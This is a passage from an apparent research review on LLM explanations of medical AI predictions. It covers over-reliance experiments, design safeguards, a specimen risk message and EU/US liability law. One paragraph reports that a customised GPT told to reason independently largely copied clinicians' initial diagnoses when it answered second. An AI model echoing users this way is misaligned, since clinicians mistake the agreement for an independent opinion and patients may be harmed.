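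In other experiments, wrong advice did mislead physicians. In the test by Chanda and colleagues, for example, physicians gave up about a third of their correct answers when an LLM disagreed with them.

The best-known example from before LLM explanations were common is a trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge why patients had acute breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which for example favoured pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own, and the biased predictions lowered this by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps that showed which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered only 2.3 points, which was not a significant improvement. Because the clinicians were usually right without AI, the trial tested resistance to faulty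 predictions much better than the skin experiment did. It shows that clinical training alone doesn't protect people from a faulty classifier, but its explanations were images, and text might work differently.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

The strongest result in favour of LLM text comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed 20 cases (2,020 assessments in total). Each case consisted of a few sentences about the patient and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses as free text.

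One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, which both made the diagnosis and wrote the explanation. In the plain format, it gave a diagnosis with little or no reasoning. In the second format, it listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short comment on each. In the third, it explained step by step how the findings led to one diagnosis. The ranges in this table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct:

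| Format | LLM's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain output | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The 12.2-point gain was significant, but the gains for the other two formats were not. Step-by-step explanations also beat the plain output by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists tell correct advice from incorrect.

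The figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this explanation. Radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 69–75% with the plain output, so the reasoning didn't help them catch more mistakes. They were somewhat more willing to accept correct diagnoses with it.

Radiologists also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the explanation was faulty. In the step-by-step group, they followed 90.8% of correct diagnoses with a correct explanation and 94.0% of those with a faulty one. This comparison is not conclusive because the cases differed in difficulty, but it suggests that many radiologists judged the diagnosis itself and paid less attention to the explanation.

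Part of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made its diagnoses more accurate, so this group received correct advice in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the group shown the plain output. One case in 20 is 5 percentage points, and radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so the extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gain.

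Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and the step-by-step format still performed better. Second, they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. On these cases the step-by-step group scored 94.0% and the plain-output group 89.6%, and the explanations had no significant effect. Radiologists without AI already scored 77.6% on them, which left less room for improvement. The researchers point out that this restriction removes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

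Radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses followed the first one most of the time, even when it was wrong. In one case, a woman who had been blind in one eye for years developed pain in that eye, and scans showed a mass there and others in her liver. She had melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step explanation connected her long-standing blindness with a tumour that had started in the eye and spread. The first diagnosis on the list was a cancer that had spread from elsewhere, and melanoma was not among the other four. Seeing alternatives made readers less cautious, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest this is because a list of named options seems complete, so readers stop looking for others.

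The study used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, so newer models would probably give better advice. That could raise the radiologists' accuracy, but they would also have fewer of the model's mistakes to learn from and might become less careful. Even this version of GPT-4, working alone, was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists.

### Why the results differ

The two experiments varied different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to, even though LLM text appeared to help radiologists most and primary care physicians least. Xu and colleagues changed only the explanation and kept the classifier's prediction the same. Spitzer and colleagues changed the prompt, which altered both the explanation and the diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only the cases with equally good advice, they also found no significant difference.

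The confidence intervals also overlap, so a benefit of 0.3 to 4.4 points over the plain prediction would fit both experiments. There is no reason to expect the same effect in two such different tasks, but the results don't show that LLM text helps one group and harms the other.

If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the radiologists could check the explanations more easily. In the eye case, the explanation mentioned the patient's long blindness and the masses in her liver, both of which were in the description the radiologists had just read. They could verify both in seconds and judge from experience whether these facts fitted the diagnosis. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, so they would have found it hard to assess a remark about the border or colour of a rash, especially for conditions they could rarely identify themselves.

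Expertise probably matters for the same reason. The radiologists worked in their own specialty and averaged more than twice as many years of experience as the physicians, who were qualified doctors but closer to beginners on this task. "Clinician" is therefore too broad a category for predicting who can safely use an explanation. A heart specialist who reads a narrative about a skin lesion may have little advantage over a patient.

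The overall quality of the advice is a less likely reason, since the AI was right about 80% of the time in both experiments, but quality would matter with a weaker system. Xu and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Groh and colleagues, in which physicians diagnosed skin conditions. In that study, an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap in physicians' performance between light and dark skin, while one with 47% accuracy widened it.

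A doctor who reads the invented diabetes narrative can check the glucose and BMI against the patient's record, as the radiologists could check the scan findings, and might notice if the narrative listed exercise as raising the risk. But a risk score is harder to check against the findings than a diagnosis, because many different probabilities are compatible with the same patient. The experiments on diagnosis may therefore overestimate how well doctors can catch a wrong risk score.

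### Why clinicians' approval is weak evidence

Developers often ask clinicians whether they like an explanation instead of testing how it affects their decisions. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes the heart-rhythm monitor whose LLM turns SHAP values into reports. It includes a survey of 12 practising cardiologists, 11 of whom reported greater trust in the system. The paper also concludes that the explanations were clear and plausible and significantly increased diagnostic confidence.

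The survey included only 12 people, so the share of all cardiologists who would agree could plausibly be as low as about 62%. Asking 1,200 people about trust still wouldn't show whether doctors would also follow wrong predictions more often.

In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, heat maps and LLM text made physicians significantly more confident, but the prediction alone did not. A developer who chose a format by physicians' confidence would therefore have rejected the prediction alone, even though it improved their accuracy the most.

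Clinicians may also approve of an explanation because it agrees with them. In the GutGPT interviews, doctors usually described using the tool to confirm a decision they had already made. This is reasonable, since a second opinion can reassure a doctor who is right, but it means that doctors can approve of an explanation that misdescribes the classifier. They would probably rate a narrative about the pneumonia model higher if it wrongly said that the model treats asthma as raising risk.

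Familiar features can increase trust in a similar way. Several participants told Rajashekar and colleagues that they couldn't trust GutGPT without knowing where its information came from, and they found its answers more useful when it cited sources. Like the published evidence in Samimi and colleagues' diabetes interface, these citations support the medical advice but not the risk score, although the advice and the score appear in the same chat window.

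The radiology experiment provides the most direct evidence that clinicians can approve of different kinds of advice equally but rely on them to different degrees, because it measured both approval and reliance. Radiologists rated the three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, but those who saw the list of five followed wrong diagnoses at least twice as often as those who saw either of the other formats. A hospital choosing a format by its radiologists' helpfulness ratings alone would have had no reason to avoid the list.

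## Designs meant to reduce over-reliance

In the radiology experiment, readers followed wrong advice more often when they saw the list of five diagnoses, even though the list seemed a sensible safeguard because doctors learn to consider alternatives. Other safeguards therefore need the same kind of test, with responses to right and wrong advice counted separately. Researchers have tested few of the designs below this way in medicine, and none with risk scores.

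### Answering before the AI does

People who see an AI's answer first may start from it and adjust too little, a bias called anchoring. Developers can try to prevent this by asking for the user's own judgment before showing the prediction. Xu and colleagues tested this in both of their skin experiments by randomly assigning the order. In the human-first groups, participants judged each photograph without the AI and then again with its help. In the AI-first groups, they judged it with the AI's help and were then asked to reconsider with the AI's output hidden.

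Final accuracy hardly depended on whether participants judged before or after seeing the AI. Lay participants who judged first scored 0.5 percentage points higher than those who saw the AI first (95% confidence interval from 1.7 lower to 2.6 higher). Physicians who judged first scored 2 points lower, with a much wider interval, from 9.1 lower to 5.0 higher.

The order may have mattered more for deference. Fully deferential participants were right only when the AI was. When the AI came first, their share was 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people, averaged over the four explanation formats, and 19 points higher among physicians who saw LLM text. Neither difference was statistically significant (for lay people, p ranged from 0.067 to 0.170, depending on the format). Adjusting for age, experience and other characteristics reduced the physicians' difference to 12.1 points (p = 0.150).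 If the researchers divided the 153 physicians evenly among the eight combinations of format and order, each group had about 19 people, so 19 points amounts to three or four physicians.

Accuracy differed significantly between the two orders only in the first round, when one group had the AI's help and the other did not. These differences show that the AI was useful, but they are not evidence for or against anchoring.

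Asking lay people for their own answer before showing them the explanation reduces their accuracy little, if at all, and may make them less deferential. Xu and colleagues call their results "clear evidence" for asking first, and MIT also reports that people became more deferential when the explanation came first, but the figures support only the weaker conclusion.

The order can also influence the AI. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked on diagnostic cases with a customised version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. According to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI often copied the clinician when it went second, although it had been instructed to reason independently. In 48% of those cases its output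 included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when it went first. These figures come from 58 cases that the researchers examined after the trial. A doctor might mistake such agreement for an independent second opinion.

In the hypothetical diabetes app, the classifier would return 27% whatever the user guessed, because the guess is not one of its inputs. The LLM could still adapt its explanation to the guess if the prompt included it, so developers should leave the guess out of the prompt.

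Users also need a question they can answer. Few people can estimate their ten-year risk of diabetes, but most can say whether they plan to have a blood test soon. If the app asked this before showing the score, users would have a decision to compare with its advice, and researchers would have the first answer they need to calculate RAIR and RSR. None of these studies tested such a question.

### Making readers stop and think

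Asking for an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgment and pushes a person to reason through a decision. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI explanations. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each one, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Of the three forcing designs, one made people answer first, one made them wait 30 seconds, and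 one made them click a button to see the suggestion.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Results from the people without AI suggest that about 49% would have been right on their own in the cases where the AI was wrong. The ordinary designs therefore preserved at most about one in six of those right answers (8/49), and the forcing designs just over half (27/49). These fractions are roughly equivalent to RSR.

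Average accuracy stayed the same, so people using the forcing designs must have made more mistakes when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people using the ordinary designs. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off in this experiment, with people relying less on both wrong and correct predictions. In diabetes screening, someone who ignores a correct high score may get a diagnosis years late, so a design that makes people more sceptical of every score could do more harm than good.

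Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so satisfaction ratings are again a poor way to judge a design.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They conclude that forcing helped people with a high need for cognition more, but this depends on the task. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% in the high group. The low group's increase, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. For the ingredient alone, the two groups gained almost equally, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. This suggests that people who dislike hard thinking can still benefit if the check is simple.

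A later paper, *Who Does What?* (2026), warns that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias in some settings. It also mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who stop paying attention when software interrupts them too often. A diabetes app that made users wait 30 seconds before every message might have the same problem.

Another form of forcing gives readers only part of the explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two tests, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People followed wrong suggestions less often with a partial explanation than with none, and least often with a full one. Full explanations probably worked best because readers could check them, for instance by adding up the lengths along a route. A user cannot check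 "+11 points for glucose" in this way, so the advantage of full explanations may not carry over to risk scores.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* treats forcing as a way of changing how much effort thinking takes. On that view, developers could also make checking easier. The diabetes app could show each value next to its date and the laboratory report it came from, so a user would notice at a glance if the glucose result was three years old.

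### Showing sources

Citations are another way to make checking easier, and Chanda and colleagues tested their effect in August 2026. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for passages, which an LLM uses to answer the question. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer.

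Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they responded to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one citation supported its answer:

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, CORA right: adopted the right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
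| Physician right at first, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Where there was apparent support, people used right advice much better but were much worse at resisting wrong advice. The 95% confidence intervals for resisting wrong advice (RSR) are 17–53% and 79–100%. These don't overlap, so the association is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the figures rest on only 48 decisions.

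It is less clear that the citations caused it. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The physicians rated the support after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues told participants to rate the citations without regard to whether the answer was right, but people can't always separate the two. The researchers propose an experiment that independently varies the answer's correctness and the quality of its citations.

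The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and none that reconsidered its own answers without help, so it can't show how much of the 11.8-point improvement came from the citations.

The physicians' confidence in well-supported answers was mostly reasonable. The top and bottom rows of the table cover the cases in which only CORA or only the physician was right at first. In these cases, CORA was right 84% of the time (121 of 144) when a citation seemed to support it, and 67% of the time (50 of 75) without apparent support. Physicians failed to adopt 61 right answers from CORA and gave up 17 right answers of their own when CORA was wrong. By these counts, a physician who always copied CORA would have scored 87.5%.

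A general warning to distrust cited answers would therefore have made these physicians less accurate. Developers would do better to help them recognise a passage that concerns the right disease but does not establish the answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest, but did not test, software that shows readers when its search found only weak evidence, shows whether a source proves the answer or merely covers the same subject, and requires a check before someone changes their answer. They also cite a finding that even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in LLM answers, so adding sources without checking them could be worse than adding none.

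For the diabetes user, a guideline could support the statement that a fasting glucose of 6.4 mmol/L is above normal, but not the 27% figure. An app that cites sources should attach each one to the sentence it supports and give the classifier's test results as the source for the score.

### Warnings and accounts of how LLMs work

Many chatbots display a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better for health information. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see this disclaimer or a series of cards with examples from health conversations. The cards described either general LLM risks or risks specific to health. Some participants also saw cards that explained why the risks arise, for instance because an LLM generates text from probabilities and its sources are hard to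 trace. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with ChatGPT and filled in a questionnaire.

The risk cards reduced average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Health-specific cards reduced trust more than general ones. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use an LLM for health questions. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 with the disclaimer, and the difference was not significant.

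Explaining how LLMs work had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.071) or decision confidence (p = 0.773). It may have reduced trust slightly, since a second statistical test gave p = 0.046, but there was no sign that it helped people decide when to rely on an LLM. This matters for health chatbots because developers might hope that understanding the technology helps users judge it better. However, the explanations covered LLMs in general, and an explanation of a particular classifier might work differently.

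Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those with a weaker understanding of LLMs trusted them more. The cards reduced trust most among people who knew less about AI. People who knew more about AI felt more confident about their decisions after seeing the cards, while those with a low need for cognition felt less confident. A long warning does correct some excessive trust among less knowledgeable users, but it may mainly help more knowledgeable users, who need it least, decide what to do.

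The experiment did not measure reliance, so it can't show whether people became better at rejecting wrong advice. Lower trust in every answer could also make someone ignore a correct one. A warning harms a person whose diabetes risk really is 27% if it leads them to dismiss the score and skip the blood test. A more specific warning, such as "this estimate is less reliable for people under 30", would at least caution some users without discouraging everyone.

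### Uncertainty, opposing reasons and varied explanations

Xu and colleagues recommend telling lay readers how uncertain the AI is in each case. Their own experiment gives some reason for doubt, because every format included the classifier's confidence and people still followed many wrong predictions. They had no group without this figure, so it may have helped somewhat. Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea more directly by adding a sentence to one of their two ordinary designs that stated the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. The results did not differ significantly from those with the explanation alone. But Zhou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which confidence information improved the match between trust and accuracy or reduced over-reliance.

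These mixed results may be partly because people can't do much with a confidence figure. A user who reads that their risk is "27%, with a range of 22–33%" learns that the estimate is rough but not how to improve it. "We did not have your HbA1c result" also conveys uncertainty, and it suggests a next step. Sun's thesis includes research on explaining the sources of a model's uncertainty in fact-checking. The same approach seems promising for risk scores, where missing tests are a common and fixable source of uncertainty, but it still needs to be evaluated with patients.

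Giving reasons for and against a prediction could also help readers notice mistakes. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises cognitive forcing for still explaining only the machine's recommendation, and proposes that software instead help people examine the hypotheses they are considering. For a suspicious mole, this could mean listing the features that suggest melanoma and those that suggest a harmless mole, and leaving the decision to the reader. In the skin experiment with lay participants, GPT-4V was instructed to do nearly the opposite and give only reasons that supported the classifier's label.

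Giving reasons against a prediction would help only if those reasons were more convincing when the prediction was wrong. An LLM can find a reassuring feature in most melanomas and a worrying one in most moles, so a two-sided explanation could leave readers just as unable to tell which predictions to reject. It could also make the software seem fair-minded and increase trust in everything it writes. The list of five diagnoses in the radiology experiment is the nearest existing test, and it made readers less cautious. But the list gave alternatives rather than arguments against its first choice, so a two-sided explanation might do better.

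Developers can also offer several kinds of explanation and let readers choose. The loan experiment by He and colleagues tested a dashboard that did this. The extra explanations mostly gave people more reasons to agree with the AI, and dashboard users gave up right answers more often when the AI disagreed, without adopting significantly more of its correct ones.

Xu and colleagues suggest giving clinicians explanations more selectively, with a brief reason in routine cases and similar cases or conflicting features when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. This would save the clinician's attention for cases where advice can change the outcome. The clinician would have to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The researchers have not yet tested this approach.

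### A specimen message

The following message applies these findings to the invented diabetes user. It assumes that the classifier predicts risk over ten years, that its developers have checked its calibration and estimated a range, and that doctors have approved the 20% threshold for a blood test. The app shows the rest of the message only after the user answers its question.

> Do you plan to have a blood test for diabetes in the next three months? Your estimated chance of developing type 2 diabetes in the next ten years is 27%. Out of 100 people with this score, we expect about 27 to develop it and 73 not to. The average in our comparison group is 12%. The true figure for people like you could reasonably be anywhere from 22% to 33%. Your fasting glucose (6.4 mmol/L) raised the estimate most. Your BMI (31) also raised it, and your exercise (three sessions a week) lowered it. Are these details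 right? These factors show how the program calculated your score, not what causes diabetes or how much your risk would fall if you lost weight. We did not know your family history, your medicines or your HbA1c, a measure of your average blood sugar. Because your score is above 20%, we recommend asking your doctor for a blood test, even if you feel well.

The evidence for its parts varies a good deal:

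| Part of the message | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Question before the score | Forcing designs reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but the effect of order on deference in the skin study was not significant. Untested for risk scores. |
| Score, period and average | Some users in the study by Ngai and colleagues could not tell what period a percentage covered. Whether stating it changes their decisions is untested. |
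| Range | Experiments on confidence statements have had mixed results. Untested for a range around a personal risk score. |
| Factors and their directions | Studies of attributions suggest that rankings are more stable than exact contributions, so the message leaves out the points. Explanations can also increase over-reliance, and this wording is untested. |
| Missing information | It follows from what the classifier received. Its effect on readers is untested. |
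| What the factors do not show | It follows from how SHAP works. The effect is untested, and the null result for explanations of how LLMs work is a reason not to expect much from it. |
| Next step | Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also told people how to respond. Untested in this message. |

Software can produce this message from a fixed template by filling in the numbers and choosing "raised" or "lowered" based on the sign of each attribution. This removes the risk of an LLM reversing a sign or adding advice. If developers use an LLM to translate or simplify the text, they can check the result automatically before anyone sees it.

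The message is fairly long, and several clinicians and students in the GutGPT trial complained about long answers. An app could show the score, the range and the next step first and put the rest behind a button, but many users would never press it. In Liao and Sundar's experiment on false health claims, only half of the people given the option to check the information did so.

To test whether the message reduces over-reliance, researchers would need cases the classifier got wrong. They could take old records of people who later had a definitive blood test, hide that result, and ask volunteers, before and after they read the message, whether each person should get tested. The records should include many people who had diabetes but received a low score, because a patient who is wrongly reassured may never have the test that would reveal the mistake.

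## Who answers for the explanation, and what the law requires

Even a well-tested design will sometimes show someone a false sentence. If that person is harmed, somebody has to find out which part of the system produced the sentence and who could have stopped it.

Suppose a hospital offers its patients a version of the invented diabetes app that also takes their medicines into account. The classifier is well calibrated and gives a risk of 27% for a patient who takes ramipril, a blood-pressure drug. SHAP correctly attributes −2 points to the drug, but the LLM writes, "Your blood-pressure medicine added 2 points to your risk." The patient shows this to a doctor, who believes it because some blood-pressure drugs do raise blood sugar, and agrees to pause the drug. Six weeks later the patient has a stroke.

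The classifier and SHAP both worked, but the LLM reversed the sign of one SHAP value. Two people then read the LLM's sentence as a statement about what the drug does to the body, which SHAP values can't show.

### Finding the step that failed

Five parties had some control over what happened:

| Party | What it controls | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier developer | Training data, the score and its calibration | Model version and test results |
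| LLM provider | The LLM and its updates | Version history and known weaknesses |
| Chatbot operator | The attribution method, the prompt, the choice of LLM, automatic checks and the final text | The patient's inputs, score, attribution, full prompt, LLM version, raw reply and the text shown |
| Hospital | Whether to offer the app, to whom, and what staff learn about it | Contract, version in use, training and complaints |
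| Clinician | The advice to the patient | What they read and why they changed the treatment |

An investigator can compare these records in order and look for the first mismatch. Rerunning the stored classifier on the patient's data gives 27% again, and rerunning SHAP gives −2. The prompt contains "−2 points (lowers the risk)", but the LLM's raw reply contains "added 2 points", so the sign changed inside the LLM. If the operator's software had dropped the minus sign while preparing the prompt, the prompt would not have given the direction, and the fault would lie with the operator's code.

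The operator has to save these records when the explanation is generated, because the LLM may word its answer differently on the next run and the provider may update the model without changing its name. Asking the LLM afterwards why it wrote the sentence is no substitute, because its answer would be another generated explanation rather than a record. The log will contain blood results and medicines, so the operator should also restrict access to it and set a deletion date.

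In this case, the chatbot operator bears most of the responsibility for the false sentence. It chose the LLM, and it was the only party that had both the attribution and the finished text. It could have compared the two with a few lines of code before the patient saw anything. The LLM provider could not have tested every app that uses its model, but it should tell its customers about errors it knows of. Before offering the app, the hospital should have asked how often the app's narratives contain errors. If the hospital had built the chatbot itself, it would also bear the operator's responsibility.

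### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* explains that hospitals can be deployers but that patients using a device for themselves are not. In the invented case, the chatbot operator is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

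Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a hospital may take on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or puts a general-purpose chatbot to a high-risk use. Under the draft, providers also cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if their marketing promotes those uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

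The Act's duties start at different times, because lawmakers postponed some of them in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Explaining certain decisions to the people affected (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 |
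| Human oversight, logs and other high-risk duties, for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same high-risk duties, for medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI system applies whatever the chatbot's level of risk, unless the context makes it obvious that it is one. The duty does not cover the accuracy of what the chatbot writes, so the hospital's app could display a clear AI label above the false sentence about ramipril and still comply with it.

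Article 14, on human oversight, is more relevant. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias and override the system. A doctor probably could not interpret the 27% correctly from a narrative that misreports the attribution. An operator that showed the attribution next to the text would have a better case for compliance.

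The Act will also require providers and deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. The logs would therefore still exist if a patient had a stroke six weeks after using the app. But a patient whom the app wrongly reassured about a ten-year risk might not discover the mistake for years, so a health app should keep its records for much longer.

Many existing tools will be temporarily exempt from these duties. Under the amended Act, a provider that put a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Replacing the LLM might count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which could affect public hospitals.

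The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The Omnibus took only machinery out of the main high-risk regime, so medical devices remain in it, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes. But EU lawmakers are also revising the law on medical devices. TÜV-Verband, the German association of technical inspection bodies, warned in its September 2026 press release *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that this reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's committee largely kept the Commission's December 2025 proposal. Health Action International's *Medical AI at risk* objected to similar amendments because devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the safeguards that give it meaning.

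### Which health systems Article 86 reaches

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if a deployer made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person must ask the deployer for the explanation, so when the hospital is the deployer, it needs a contract that lets it get the information from the chatbot operator.

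Article 86 excludes most medical AI because it covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Medical devices usually qualify in the second way. EU law counts software that predicts disease in an individual as a medical device, so the diabetes app would probably be high-risk as a product and fall outside Article 86. The patient who had the stroke could not use the article to demand an explanation from the hospital.

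The Commission's draft gives examples of health systems on both sides of the line:

| System | Position under Annex III in the draft |
|---|---|
| Identifies people who need preventive care without affecting their access to it | Outside |
| Invites people to screening for a public authority and checks whether they are eligible | Inside |
| Decides which patients an emergency department sees first, without a clinical assessment | Inside |
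| Judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service, without a clinical assessment | Inside |
| Sorts patients into stages of disease by the way they walk | Inside |
| Summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits | Inside, but exempt if the official reviews the information |

A patient's right to an explanation does not depend on how much the explanation matters to them. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the draft counts heart tracings as biometric data. A heart-rhythm monitor that sorts patients by disease could therefore fall under Annex III, while a diabetes app that uses blood results would not. Annex III also covers tools that assess risk or set prices for health insurance. If an insurer used the 27% figure to raise someone's premium, that person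 could have a right to an explanation that the hospital's patient lacks.

Emergency triage tools are harder to classify because they can also be medical devices. Osborne Clarke reads the draft as applying both routes to high-risk status at once, which would bring such a tool within Article 86. But the draft also states that the triage systems that become high-risk through Annex III are those "that do not constitute medical devices". A hospital therefore cannot tell from the draft whether patients could demand an explanation of a triage device's role.

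Operators probably cannot avoid the rules by treating the explanation as a separate product. The European Commission proposes to classify several AI systems as one when together they influence a decision about a person. This would cover a classifier and the LLM that explains its predictions if a nurse uses the explanation to decide whom to see first. The exemption for minor or preparatory tasks would not apply, because it excludes systems that profile people, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include predictions about health.

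The timetable also makes it unclear whether patients can use this right yet. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. A hospital could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so the right does not yet cover any. A patient could reply that lawmakers would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted that result. A cautious hospital would answer a patient's request for an explanation.

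### Automated decisions and data protection

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc takes this to refer mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) gives the person concerned a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

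The Court of Justice explained this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute over the answer reached the Court.

The Court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complicated formula is not enough. Telling the person how much different data would have changed the result could be acceptable. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

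A narrative with a reversed sign would fail this test, however readable it was, because it would misdescribe how the software used the person's data. A faithful SHAP narrative would come closer to passing, but it would still not show how different data would have changed the result. The ruling therefore favours counterfactual explanations, or at least gives operators a good reason to offer them.

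Whether the ruling covers a health score depends on how the score is used. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. A health score would probably qualify if a hospital's software refused a screening appointment to everyone below 20%, but probably not if a patient read 27% and discussed it with a doctor who made up their own mind. The invented case is somewhere in between, since the doctor seems to have decided on the basis of one sentence from the app.

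Even without an automated decision, the patient can use the GDPR's general right of access to request the personal data the operator holds, which should include the stored score and arguably the message. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) notes that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. The Court's ruling concerned credit, so hospitals still have to work out what a patient needs to know.

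### Decision support in the United States

In the United States, the legal requirements for health software depend largely on whether it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from this category. To be excluded, the software must display or analyse medical information and support recommendations to a health professional, and it must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

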